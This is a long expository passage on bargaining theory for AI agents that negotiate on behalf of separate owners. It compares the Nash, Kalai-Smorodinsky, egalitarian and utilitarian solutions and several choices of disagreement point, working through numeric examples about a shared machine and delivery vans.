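| Symmetric | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from ties |
| Unaffected by a change of unit | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independent of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonic | No | Yes, if the other party's maximum stays the same | Yes | No |

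### The case for adding utilities

AI researchers often use the utilitarian sum without much discussion. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Baumann (2022) designs a planning agent that hands out rewards and penalties to make other agents cooperate, and measures how socially desirable an outcome is by the sum of rewards. This causes little trouble in a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players' payoffs are on the same scale and mutual cooperation treats them alike. In the machine example, however, maximizing the sum gives A everything and B nothing, which looks very unfair.

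Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took for granted that people's welfare should be added up. The economist John Harsanyi supplied arguments for this without assuming that happiness is a quantity that can be summed.

One of them concerns an arbitrator who has to rank the possible agreements. Suppose the owners and the arbitrator all choose consistently between lotteries, in the sense that utility theory requires, and that the arbitrator is indifferent between two agreements whenever both owners are. Harsanyi proved that the arbitrator must then rank agreements by a weighted sum of the owners' utilities.

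His other argument is about impartiality. In Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), an impartial person judges a situation as if she had an equal chance of being in anyone's place, with that person's circumstances and tastes. Someone with an equal chance of being A or B, who wants the best expected result for herself, would maximise the average of their utilities. With a fixed number of people, this is equivalent to maximising the sum.

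An agent that follows the Nash solution breaks Harsanyi's consistency condition. Giving A all the hours has a Nash product of zero, and so does giving B all it can use and leaving the rest idle. A coin toss between these two agreements has a product of 50 × 20 = 1,000, so the agent would strongly prefer the toss to either agreement, even though it considers both equally worthless. Harsanyi's arbitrator, if indifferent between the two agreements, would also be indifferent between either one and the toss.

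Many people would say that the Nash agent is not making a mistake, because the toss gives B a fair chance and so really is better. Anyone who thinks this should reject Harsanyi's consistency condition for the arbitrator, which the proof requires. The impartiality argument is harder to dismiss, but it requires a way of comparing A's utility with B's, which the Nash solution does not.

### Comparing one owner's utility with another's

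The numbers in the machine example come from a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s and Nash adopted. It measures a person's utility by her choices between lotteries. We assign 0 to B's worst outcome, no hours, and 40 to its best, 80 hours. If B is indifferent between 40 hours for certain and a coin toss between 0 and 80 hours, then 40 hours must have a utility of 20. B's choices determine every number except the first two, which are arbitrary. Any other pair would describe B's preferences just as well, as long as the better outcome got the higher number.

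Now suppose B's developer triples all of B's utilities, so that an hour is worth 1.5 to B instead of 0.5 and 80 hours are worth 120. B would still make the same choices.

Tripling B's utilities triples the Nash product of every agreement, so the Nash solution stays the same. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't change either, because B's maximum also triples and each agreement still gives B the same fraction of it. But an hour now adds more to the utilitarian sum if B gets it than if A does, so the utilitarian solution changes from giving B nothing to giving B its maximum of 80 hours, leaving A with 20.

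| Solution | Hours (A, B) at first | Hours (A, B) after tripling B's unit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 55.6, 44.4 | 55.6, 44.4 |
| Egalitarian | 33.3, 66.7 | 60, 40 |
| Utilitarian | 100, 0 | 20, 80 |

The egalitarian solution instead gives B fewer hours, because each hour now adds more to B's measured utility and B needs fewer of them to match A.

The utilitarian solution jumps so far partly because the utilities in the example are linear. Usually the first hours matter more than the last. Suppose B's utility rises with the square root of its hours, and 80 hours are still worth 40. The utilitarian solution then gives B 5 hours before the change of unit and 45 after it. This is less abrupt, but B still gets nine times as many hours just because the unit changed.

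For agents with separate owners, this is a practical problem as much as a philosophical one. One owner's agent might take its utilities from a questionnaire with a scale of one to ten, and the other's from the estimated profit on each job. Nothing ensures that the units match. An owner could also triple its numbers on purpose, and if both owners did this, the allocation would go to whoever was less restrained. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions such inflation has no effect. (Other lies can still pay. If B pretends that it can use all 100 hours, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises its share from 44.4 hours to 50, while the Nash solution ignores the claim.)

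Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sees these solutions as relying on two incompatible ideas of utility. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions treat utility numbers as meaningful only within one person's preferences, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions treat them as amounts of something real, such as what each party would be willing to pay. If an hour had the same value for A and B, the egalitarian solution would be 50 hours each, and the utilitarian sum would be the same for every division that uses all the hours, including that one. In effect, the Nash solution picks the exchange rate between the owners' utilities at which a single division gives them equal gains and the highest total.

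### Ways of putting utilities on one scale

A designer who wants to use the sum has several ways to fix the units. Each involves a judgement about what should count equally.

The easiest normalisation sets every owner's disagreement utility at 0 and its best possible outcome at 1. Changing the original units then makes no difference. In the machine example, each hour is worth 1/100 to A and 1/80 to B, so the normalised utilitarian solution gives B its full 80 hours. This reverses the original result, and the only reason is that B runs out of work sooner. If B could use the whole machine, the two owners would tie. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, constructs a more extreme example, in which one party has only a tiny advantage after normalisation and maximising the sum still gives it everything. He connects this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's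 "utility monster", a being that gains more from every sacrifice than others lose by it.

This normalisation also treats each owner's best outcome as equally important, so an owner who would be mildly pleased to have the machine counts for as much as one whose business depends on it.

Another approach is to measure everything in money. This works well for firms, particularly if they can pay each other. In Nash's example, two boys, Bill and Jack, barter a book, a ball, a pen and other small things. Without money, the Nash solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. If they could also pay each other, and their utility were measured in money, each item would go to whichever boy valued it more. By Nash's numbers, the total gain would be 18, and Bill would pay Jack until each had gained 9.

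The same would happen with the machine if the utilities were pounds. A would use all 100 hours, since it earns more from them, and pay B £50. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions would all give this outcome, which would also maximise the sum of utilities. A designer who can let the agents make payments therefore mostly avoids having to choose between solutions. But willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need, so money is a worse common unit when one owner is a person on a low income and the other is a company.

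The third possibility is to estimate how much an outcome matters to someone. Harsanyi's *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) describes this as using a single psychological function that takes a person's situation and characteristics and returns her utility. Nobody knows the true function, so people use a rough version of it, and Harsanyi expects significant errors, especially about people from very different backgrounds. A language model could make such estimates, but it would probably make the same sort of errors, and two models might make different errors.

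Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* revives the economist Francis Edgeworth's suggestion to use the smallest improvement in happiness that a person can notice as the common unit. This is a definite proposal for people, but it is hard to see how it would apply to a business such as a bakery.

### The utilitarian's reply

A utilitarian can accept that comparing people's utilities is difficult and still say that fairness requires it. Harsanyi gives the example of a concert ticket that he can't use and wants to give to a friend. He would naturally ask which friend would enjoy it most, and he argues that his answer could be wrong and still be meaningful. Ng argues that economists can study demand and efficiency without comparing people's utilities, but can't answer questions about equality and distribution that way.

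Tripling B's numbers may only be a change of notation, or it may reflect a discovery, for instance that B is a clinic whose jobs matter three times as much to the people involved as anyone had thought. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are scale-invariant, so they give B the same hours in both cases. This prevents B's owner from gaining hours by exaggerating, but it is also a weakness, because B gets no more hours when its owner truthfully reports a greater need.

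The rules also call for different comparisons between people's utilities. Harsanyi notes that adding utilities requires a common unit but not a common zero, because only each person's gains and losses matter. A rule that favours whoever is worst off has to compare absolute levels of well-being. The egalitarian bargaining solution compares gains over the disagreement point, so it needs a common unit but not a comparison of absolute levels. It can therefore treat a rich owner and a poor one as equals if their gains are equal.

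Which side is right probably depends on the agent's job. If an agent represents an owner who has never agreed to subsidise anyone, and the other side reports its own utilities, it seems sensible to ignore claims about how strongly that side prefers an outcome. But a public body that shares its machine among hospitals has the information and authority to compare their needs, so its agents should presumably do so.

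### How risk aversion affects the shares

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* notes that the Nash solution does not depend on the unit of B's utility but does depend on the shape of B's utility curve. This is awkward because the method of von Neumann and Morgenstern measures utility by choices between lotteries, so the Nash solution depends on how a party feels about risk.

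Suppose B's utility rises with the square root of its hours, as in the earlier variation. B is then risk-averse, and would accept 20 hours for certain in place of a coin toss between 0 and 80, although the toss averages 40. The agent now maximises (100 − h) × √h, where h is the number of hours for B. This gives B 33.3 hours, a third less than its former 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives B less, 34.4 hours instead of 44.4.

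A solution that gives worse terms to the party more afraid of a breakdown makes sense as a description of real bargaining, where that party will accept them to avoid one. It is harder to defend as a rule for an agent that only imagines the bargaining, because there is no breakdown to fear, and people with little money in reserve often have good reason to be cautious.

The effect is well established for both solutions when the result of the agreement is certain. Lahiri (1988), in *Risk Sensitivity in Bargaining and A Monotone Solution to Nashs bargaining Problem*, finds the same disadvantage in another solution, which he proposes, and extends the result to several parties, where all the opponents of a more risk-averse party benefit. But the effect depends on the underlying theory of choice. Volij and Winter (2000), in *On Risk Aversion And Bargaining Outcomes*, replace expected utility with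 a different account of how people weigh risks. There, risk aversion affects the outcome only when the outcome is random, and then it increases a party's share.

A designer who doesn't want to penalize cautious owners can leave attitudes to risk out of the agent's figures. If the agent applies the Nash formula to hours, or to the expected value of the work done, a cautious owner gets the same as a bold one. The numbers are then no longer utilities in Nash's sense, so his axioms no longer justify the formula in the same way. That seems acceptable when the alternative is to give people less for being cautious. The designer should still specify which kind of number the agent uses, because otherwise one developer might fit a curve to the owner's choices between gambles while another counts hours.

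### Three or more parties

The Nash and utilitarian solutions both extend easily to larger groups. For the Nash solution, the same axioms still lead to maximizing the product of everyone's gains.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can leave resources unused when there are three owners. Suppose a third owner, C, wants only the machine's backup drive, which A and B never use. A and B can each have at most 55.6 per cent of their maximum, as before. If all three must get the same fraction, C also gets 55.6 per cent of what it wants, and the rest of the drive stays empty even though giving it to C would not hurt A or B.

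*Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) gives an example with three parties, on a scale where each party's maximum is 1. The parties can have (0.6, 0.6, 0.7), but the straightforward extension of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects (0.6, 0.6, 0.6).

Under the repair they discuss, the lexicographic maxmin solution, the agent first makes the smallest fraction as large as possible. Among the agreements that achieve this, it makes the next smallest fraction as large as possible, and so on through the remaining fractions. This gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.7), and C gets its whole drive. With two parties the procedure always gives the ordinary Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so a designer loses nothing by specifying the lexicographic version from the start. Driesen's (2015) *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky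 Solutions* studies versions for several parties that give some of them more weight than others.

Larger groups also weaken the guarantees. With n parties, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions guarantee each party only 1/n of its maximum gain, so an owner in a group of ten could end up with a tenth of its maximum. The utilitarian solution guarantees no minimum gain for any group size.

### Matching the solution to the use

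Steinerberger finds that when each party's utility runs from 0 to 1, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are never more than 0.372 apart, while the utilitarian solution can be 0.707 away from either. So deciding whether to add utilities usually matters more than choosing between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky.

However, a maximum distance of 0.372 isn't negligible. In the machine example, the two solutions would be this far apart if B could use at most 50 hours. The Nash solution would then give B all 50, which is B's maximum but only half of A's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give each owner two thirds of its maximum, or 66.7 hours for A and 33.3 for B. Steinerberger thinks that the Nash solution may give too much weight to B's advantage and that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it none. He also mentions some experimental evidence that people tend to prefer the Kalai-Smorodinsky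 solution.

The Nash solution is the better default for agents that belong to different owners and have no trustworthy common unit of utility. It works with incomplete lists of options and any number of parties, and it only requires multiplying the parties' gains for each option. Its main weaknesses are that it penalizes risk aversion, which a designer can avoid by choosing the utility figures carefully, and that an improvement in the available options can leave someone worse off.

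The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution suits fewer cases, those in which both agents know all the options and can verify each owner's maximum. Sharing a machine with a known capacity and audited workloads might qualify. The solution is also the better choice if the owners will keep adding options and need some assurance that this won't hurt them, as long as they understand that a rise in the other owner's maximum can still leave them worse off.

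Kapeller and Steinerberger consider a divorcing couple who can take any contested item to a court that decides at random, after which the couple's chosen solution divides everything else. In one example, one party gains on average from each appeal under the Nash solution, and so has a reason to keep disputing items. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the same party gains far less from a small dispute. This could matter for AI agents, which can raise many objections with little effort. But the argument assumes that appeals are free and that the court decides at random, and a designer could more simply limit the number of appeals.

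The utilitarian solution suits parties that already have a common purpose. Two departments of one company should usually give the machine to whichever earns more from it, since the company gets the total either way. The solution can also work among separate owners who share many decisions of roughly equal size, if each can expect to benefit about half the time. In a single large decision between strangers, the losing owner would have to accept nothing to maximise a total it has no share in, and few owners would authorise an agent to agree to that.

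The egalitarian solution needs the same trustworthy unit as the utilitarian one, but it equalises the parties' gains instead of maximising their total. Two firms that measure the benefits of a joint project in pounds might well prefer it, because it is easy to explain and neither can lose when the project grows. It is a poor choice when one party gains very little from each hour, or from whatever else they are dividing. If an hour were worth only 0.1 to B, the egalitarian solution would still give B its full 80 hours, for a gain of 8, but it would limit A to 8 hours and leave the machine idle for the remaining 12.

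## Choosing the disagreement point

In the machine example so far, owners A and B get nothing unless their agents agree. Real owners usually have something to fall back on. Suppose A could rent time on another computer and get a utility of 40 from it, while B has an old machine that would give B a utility of 5. If the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (40, 5), the agreement changes, even though the shared machine and the owners' uses for it stay the same.

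The Nash solution now maximises (uA − 40)(uB − 5). On the frontier uA = 100 − 2uB, so the product is (60 − 2uB)(uB − 5), which is highest when uB = 17.5 and uA = 65. A needs 40 hours to match its fallback and B needs 10. The solution splits the remaining 50 hours equally between the owners, so A gets 65 hours in total and B gets 35.

For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the agent first finds the most each owner could get without pushing the other below its fallback. A could get 90, a gain of 50, and B could get 30, a gain of 25. Giving each owner half of its maximum gain fully uses the machine, so the result is again (65, 17.5). Under the egalitarian solution, each owner gains 16.7, which gives (56.7, 21.7).

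The utilitarian solution does not depend on the fallbacks, so it stays at (100, 0). B would refuse that and use its old machine instead. If the designer rules out agreements that leave an owner below its fallback, the highest remaining sum is at (90, 5).

The disagreement point can matter more than the choice of bargaining solution. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), replacing the Nash solution with Kalai-Smorodinsky lowers B's utility by 2.8. Keeping the Nash solution but moving the disagreement point to (40, 5), where the two solutions coincide, lowers it by 7.5.

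### Baseline or floor

In these calculations, the agent uses the fallbacks as a baseline for measuring each owner's gain. It can instead use them as a floor, measuring gains from some other point and using the fallbacks only to check that nobody would do better by leaving.

With a baseline of (0, 0) and a floor of (40, 5), the Nash solution gives (50, 25). Both owners are above their floors, so the agreement stands. If A's fallback rises to 60, A would rather leave than accept 50, so the agent picks the best agreement that gives A at least 60, which is (60, 20). If the baseline were (60, 5) instead, A would get 75 and B 12.5.

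In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) criticise economists for "naively" using outside options as disagreement payoffs. A bargainer who has been offered 50 can't credibly threaten to leave for something worth 40. They predict that, when bargainers are rational, an outside option affects the deal only if it is worth more than the bargainer would get without it. In their experiment, this prediction did well compared with the usual method's.

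Economists call the floor rule "deal-me-out" and the baseline rule "split-the-difference". Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, compared versions of both for agreements that nobody enforces. They assume that people are honest but find it hard to resist temptation, and a version of deal-me-out that allows for temptation clearly did best in their experiment. Their setting is closer to virtual bargaining than an ordinary contract is, because the players negotiate over which strategies to use in a game and can break the agreement without material punishment. However, the players actually make an agreement, which virtual bargainers only imagine.

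Here are the utilities (A, B) under each treatment of the fallbacks. The floor column keeps (0, 0) as the baseline.

| Solution | No fallbacks | (40, 5) as a floor | (40, 5) as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (50, 25) | (50, 25) | (65, 17.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (55.6, 22.2) | (55.6, 22.2) | (65, 17.5) |
| Egalitarian | (33.3, 33.3) | (40, 30) | (56.7, 21.7) |
| Utilitarian | (100, 0) | (90, 5) | (100, 0) |

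The floor changes the egalitarian result because A would leave if it got only 33.3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky entry depends on the order of the steps. If the agent deletes every agreement below the floor before it finds the owners' maximums, the maximums are 90 and 30 instead of 100 and 40, and the solution becomes (60, 20). A specification that combines this solution with a floor must therefore state the order. The order makes no difference with the Nash solution, because of the independence axiom.

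A floor also removes the gain from small exaggerations. If A claims a fallback of 48 when the truth is 40, its utility rises from 65 to 69 with a baseline but stays at 50 with a floor. A large lie still works, since claiming 60 gets A 60 under a floor. An agent that uses floors should therefore at least demand evidence for any claim that would change the agreement.

The baseline treatment makes sense when talks might collapse by accident at any moment and leave both sides with their fallbacks. A then has less to fear from each delay than B does, so even a fallback of 40 should improve A's terms. Imagined talks can't collapse by accident, so the floor seems the better default for agents that never actually negotiate, unless the designer wants to predict a real negotiation in which breakdown is a serious risk. Whether it is fair for a better fallback to earn better terms is a separate question.

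A designer who uses outside options as floors still needs a baseline. The split of (50, 25) uses (0, 0) as its baseline, which is roughly what the owners get while they argue and the machine stands idle. In other cases, the designer has several candidates for the baseline.

### What each party would do on its own

To compare the candidates, suppose a completed delivery is worth 10 to each firm, each of the two vans costs 4 to run, and any van that goes out carries both firms' goods. If only one firm drives, it gets 6 and the other gets 10. If both drive, each gets 6, and if neither drives, they get nothing. By taking turns, they can average 8 each.

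The non-cooperative equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the game without any agreement, is an obvious disagreement point because it describes what the parties would do if each pursued its own interest. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* argues for a disagreement point of this kind on the grounds that the other side would really act that way if talks failed. A party that chose an action only to extract a better deal would regret that choice as soon as it had to carry it out.

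A designer who uses the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point must also specify which equilibrium if the game has more than one, as the van game does. In one equilibrium, the florist always drives, so the bakery gets 10 and she gets 6. This outcome is already on the Pareto frontier, so if it is the disagreement point, neither firm can gain without the other losing, and the agreement is that she always drives. The equilibrium in which the bakery always drives has the opposite result. In a third, each firm drives with probability 0.6 and gets 6 on average. From a disagreement point of (6, 6), the Nash bargaining solution gives (8, 8), so the firms take turns.

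Another problem arises with three or more parties. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies cooperation among agents that can't communicate and so, like virtual bargainers, choose a compromise without actually bargaining. He finds the equilibrium a natural baseline for them, but constructs an example that he thinks counts strongly against it.

We can illustrate his numbers by adding a café to the van example. While the bakery and the florist each run a van, both vans pass the café and drop off its supplies, and the bakery, florist and café get 5, 5 and 15. If the two firms share a van and skip the café, they get 8 each and the café gets 5. If the shared van still stops at the café, the three get 6, 6 and 17.

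The equilibrium is for everyone to act separately, so the baseline is (5, 5, 15). With this baseline, the Nash solution selects the shared van with the stop. But the bakery and the florist could leave the café out and get 8 each, and no agreement that gives the café at least 15 can give both of them that much. In effect, the equilibrium baseline entitles the café to a benefit it had only because the other two weren't cooperating.

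Treutlein suggests a baseline intended to prevent such departures. Each party's baseline is the best payoff it could secure if the others took the actions worst for it, chosen only from those that would be part of an efficient compromise for some group. This rules out acting from spite but lets the others cooperate without that party. The café's baseline falls from 15 to 5, and the other two stay at 5. The Nash solution then gives (7, 7, 11). This brings the two firms closer to the 8 each they could get without the café, but they would still have a reason to leave, so the suggestion doesn't achieve stability even in this example.

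With two parties, departures of this kind can't happen, and an equilibrium is a reasonable baseline if the designer specifies which one. With more parties, the agent should also check whether some of them could do better by themselves. How much this matters depends on whether they could actually leave, which they can't if the café has a contract that guarantees its deliveries.

### The guaranteed minimum

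A party's guaranteed minimum, or maximin, is the best result it can secure whatever the other side does. The agent finds the worst result each of its strategies could give, then chooses the strategy whose worst result is best. A firm that sends out its van gets 6 whatever the other does, and a firm that doesn't might get nothing, so the guaranteed minimums are (6, 6) and the firms again take turns.

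This minimum is easier to compute than an equilibrium. An agent needs only its own party's payoffs and a list of the other party's possible actions, so it doesn't have to predict which action the other party will take. Each party also has only one such minimum.

The weakness of using guaranteed minimums as the baseline is the assumption that the other side may do its worst. If the bakery can park across the florist's loading bay, her guaranteed minimum has to allow for it, even if the bakery has never considered doing so. This lowers her baseline and therefore her share. The party with more power to do harm thus gains an advantage before anyone has made a threat. A designer can reduce the problem by counting only lawful actions, or only actions the other party might take for ordinary business reasons.

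The two minimums may also not correspond to any single outcome. Each is what one party gets against a hostile opponent, and the two parties can't always hold each other to their minimums at the same time. The minimums can still serve as a baseline, which only has to measure gains, but the result is harder to explain to an owner who asks what would have happened otherwise.

### The status quo

The status quo is whatever the parties have now. For the bakery and the florist, it is two half-empty vans and utilities of (6, 6), which the agents could check against the businesses' accounts. It is the easiest candidate to verify, and two separately built agents could look up the same figure. Owners will also find it natural to judge a deal by whether it leaves them better off than today.

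The status quo works less well as the disagreement point when it is about to end. If the bakery's van won't pass its next inspection, last year's accounts overstate what the bakery would have without an agreement. The agent should then estimate how things would continue without one, but this loses much of the simplicity that made the status quo attractive. For a newly bought machine that nobody has used, the only status quo is that it stands idle.

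Miller, Montero and Vanberg, in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, point out that the parties to a negotiation may value the continuation of the status quo differently. When agreement has to be unanimous, the party that minds the status quo least has an advantage, because it can veto anything worse than what it already has. The Nash product gives every party such a veto. Under majority voting, the others could go ahead without a party that is hard to please.

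Using the status quo as the disagreement point also protects whatever arrangement is already in place. Suppose two rival bakeries already charge the virtual bargaining price of 15 and an agent considers returning to the competitive price of 14. Both bakeries would veto the cut because it lowers their profits, just as the customers could veto a rise to 15 if the status quo were 14.

### Correcting for past wrongs

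In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argues that a fair bargain can't start from advantages that one party got at the other's expense. His proviso, adapted from John Locke, forbids people to better their own position by making someone else worse off than that person would have been in their absence. He excludes gains that break the proviso from the baseline for bargaining.

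Part of Gauthier's argument is practical. He imagines masters who offer to free their slaves in return for the same services, given voluntarily. Both sides might gain, since the masters would no longer have to pay for coercion. But once the coercion stopped, the former slaves would have no reason to keep serving. This matters for virtual bargaining because usually nobody enforces the result, although Gauthier assumes that the injured party becomes free to refuse.

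To apply the proviso, an agent has to work out what the fallbacks would be without the wrong. Suppose A's fallback is worth 40 only because A kept B's server. If A had not kept it, A's fallback would be 20 and B's would be 15. With (20, 15) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives (45, 27.5) instead of (65, 17.5).

The arithmetic is simple, but establishing the facts is hard. A's and B's agents will have different accounts of how the server changed hands, and they can't settle the dispute by simulating a negotiation, because the negotiation can't begin without a baseline. The agents also need a rule about how far back to look. A workable compromise is to correct only for wrongs that both owners or a court have acknowledged, and to write the corrected figures into the specification. That would leave many real injustices in the baseline, but an agent that corrected for past wrongs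 on its own judgement would probably lose the trust of at least one owner.

### Drawing a dictator at random

All these candidates require the agent to know something about what happens without an agreement. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) proposes a baseline that depends only on the possible agreements. If two parties fail to agree, a fair coin toss decides which of them may impose any agreement. That party chooses the agreement that is best for itself, and if several are tied, it chooses the one among them that is best for the other party. Each party's baseline is its average utility over the two results of the toss.

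In the machine example, A as dictator takes all 100 hours, which gives (100, 0). B as dictator takes the 80 hours it can use and has to leave the rest to A, which gives (20, 40). The average of the two is (60, 20). This point happens to lie on the frontier, so it is already the agreement, with 60 hours for A and 40 for B.

If the frontier has a bend in it, the average falls short of the frontier, so both parties can still gain. Soileau then discards every agreement that gives a party less than its average, imagines a new coin toss among those left, and repeats. Each round at least halves the range of the remaining agreements, so the procedure converges on a single agreement. In the previous section's example, the joint job is worth 90 to A and 23 to B. The first average is still (60, 20), the next is about (75.7, 25.1), and the third is (78.4, 25.8), which lies on the frontier. B therefore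 gains from the new software, whereas it lost under the Nash solution with a baseline of (0, 0).

The later rounds are harder to justify than the first. A party that refused to agree would face the original coin toss, in which the dictator could choose anything, not just the agreements that had survived so far. Soileau justifies moving from one round to the next by Nash's independence axiom, under which discarding agreements that nobody would choose leaves the solution unchanged. Anyone who doubts that axiom can stop after the first round and treat (60, 20) as an ordinary baseline. The Nash solution is then (81.2, 25.1), which is not very different.

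The method also assumes that both parties judge a gamble only by its average payoff. A small firm might well not do so when the alternative to a moderate deal is a coin toss for everything.

This baseline is attractive for AI agents because no owner can improve its terms by finding a better fallback. But the result depends heavily on which agreements are listed as possible. Suppose someone adds an option worth 101 to A and -100 to B, because it uses the whole machine and deletes B's stored data. As dictator, A would choose it to gain one extra unit. B then gets 3.6 instead of 20 in the original example, even though the agents would never agree on the added option. The rule against waste doesn't help, since sparing B's data would make A worse off. A designer who uses this baseline should limit what the imagined dictator may do at least as strictly as what the agents may do.

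Esteban (2015), in *A Theory of Agreements in the Shadow of Conflict*, also derives the disagreement point from the set of possible outcomes, but replaces the coin toss with an account of how an open conflict over those outcomes would end. This approach is more realistic where conflict is likely, but it requires a theory of who would win.

### The baseline in the formal theory

The formal theory of virtual bargaining uses a different disagreement point from all of these. A party's worst payoff from an agreement is the least it could get, allowing for the other side cheating. The theory takes the lowest of these worst payoffs for each party across all feasible agreements. The agent has to list the feasible agreements, find the lowest worst payoff for the bakery and the lowest for the florist, and use the pair as the disagreement point.

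Those figures can come from different agreements. Suppose the firms have decided to share a van and each has to send its goods to one of their two yards. If both send their goods to the bakery's yard, the bakery gets 2 and the florist gets 1. If both use the florist's yard, the florist gets 2 and the bakery gets 1. If the goods go to different yards, neither firm gets anything. This game is called the Battle of the Sexes.

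If each firm must name a definite yard, only the two meeting places are feasible agreements, with worst payoffs of (2, 1) for the bakery's yard and (1, 2) for the florist's. The lowest of these for each firm is 1, from meeting at the other firm's yard. The baseline is therefore (1, 1), which no feasible agreement gives. Melkonyan and colleagues mention this feature of the game.

It disappears if the firms may randomize. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm sends its goods to its own yard with probability 2/3 and gets 2/3 on average. This equilibrium is a feasible agreement, as every Nash equilibrium is. No feasible agreement can be worse for either firm, because each can guarantee itself an average of 2/3 by choosing its own yard with probability 1/3. The baseline therefore becomes (2/3, 2/3), and both figures come from the same agreement.

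Neudert considers the theory's disagreement point implausible and its definition of the worst payoff inconsistent. He also objects to the assumption that a party who breaks an agreement won't do so out of spite. He proposes a new disagreement point, which he argues would justify, for any number of players, a slightly weaker assumption than the absence of spite. He also generalises the worst payoff to games with more than two players.

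The yards example supports the objection to the disagreement point. From a baseline of (1, 1), the florist gains nothing by meeting at the bakery's yard and the bakery gains nothing by meeting at the florist's, so both Nash products are zero. A tie might be right for a symmetrical game, but the baseline and both products would be the same if the bakery's yard were worth 10 to the bakery instead of 2. The theory therefore couldn't distinguish between (10, 1) and (1, 2). The same thing happens whenever there are exactly two feasible agreements and the parties rank them in opposite orders. If random choices were allowed in the game with (10, 1) and (1, 2), the baseline would be about (0.91, 0.67), and the theory would favor the bakery's yard, with a product of 3.03 against 0.12 for the florist's.

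The objection about spite is also reasonable, since in the earlier game with strategies H, L and N a single tie broken out of spite turned a worst payoff of 34 into a loss. The objection about inconsistency is that the definition assumes the worst about whether the other party will cheat, but the best about which of several equally profitable ways of cheating it will choose. One can defend this combination as a modelling convenience, but a cautious agent has no obvious reason to make both assumptions.

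Another difficulty is that replacing an agreement the parties don't choose can change which of the others they do choose. In the earlier example from Melkonyan and colleagues, the agreements had worst payoffs of (2, 2), (7, 9) and (8, 8), and the Nash product favoured (8, 8) by 36 to 35. If the first agreement is replaced with one that has worst payoffs of (0, 5), the baseline becomes (0, 5), the products become 7 × 4 = 28 for (7, 9) and 8 × 3 = 24 for (8, 8), and the parties choose (7, 9).

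In general, (7, 9) wins whenever the second party's baseline is more than 1 above the first party's. The egalitarian rule, which maximizes the smaller gain, also switches from (8, 8) to (7, 9) in this example. Both agreements' payoffs sum to 16, so a utilitarian would be indifferent between them whatever the baselines.

A reversal is reasonable if the second party's position has really improved. But suppose the agreement with (0, 5) is added to the original three without replacing any of them. The first party's lowest figure is now 0 and the second party's is still 2. Measured from (0, 2), the products are 7 × 7 = 49 for (7, 9) and 8 × 6 = 48 for (8, 8), so the parties again switch to (7, 9). Adding the new agreement lowers the first party's figure from 8 to 7, even though nobody would choose that agreement and it isn't what would happen if talks failed.

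With this baseline, an agent that overlooks a terrible agreement can reach a different answer from one that finds it. This undermines one of the main reasons for preferring the Nash solution, which is that it works with an incomplete list of options.

The guaranteed minimum avoids both problems because it depends on what the parties can do, not on which agreements are feasible. In the case of the yards, neither firm can guarantee itself anything with a definite choice, so the baseline is (0, 0). The products for (10, 1) and (1, 2) are then 10 and 2. A designer could keep the theory's test for feasible agreements and use guaranteed minimums only in the final step, with the same limit on harmful actions as before.

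### Putting the pieces together for the vans

For two established firms, a sensible specification would use the status quo as the baseline and treat each firm's outside option as the minimum it must receive. It should specify which period the figures come from, such as the twelve months before either firm installed its agent, and who may revise them if a van breaks down permanently.

If the disagreement point for the bakery and the florist is (6, 6), the firms take turns driving and get 8 each. If the butcher offers the florist a shared van worth 7 to her, the agreement stays the same. If he offers her one worth 9, the bakery has to match it by driving more often, and the agreement becomes (7, 9). If the designer had instead used the offer of 9 as the florist's payoff in the disagreement point, the florist would have got 9.5 and the bakery 6.5.

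If the butcher offered the florist 11, the bakery couldn't match it, because she gets only 10 even when the bakery drives every day. No agreement between the florist and the bakery would then satisfy both floors. Her agent should report that she would do better with the butcher. Its instructions must allow this, because an agent told only to find the best agreement with the bakery might settle for whichever one comes closest to satisfying both floors.

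## Deciding whether threats count

The fallbacks of 40 and 5 come from what the owners would do for their own benefit. A would rent another computer, and B would go back to its old machine. But A could also use some of its rented time to flood B's old machine with junk traffic. The attack would take up time that A would have used for 10 units' worth of its own work, leaving A with 30. It would also knock out B's system and drive away customers, leaving B with −15.

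A would do this only to get a better deal, and the designer has to decide whether the agents should take it into account.

### Threats in Nash's model

Nash's first bargaining paper took the disagreement point as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, describe the model in roughly these steps:

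1. Each party chooses a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement. It may choose at random between several actions.
2. The two threats together determine the disagreement point.
3. The parties apply the Nash solution from that point.

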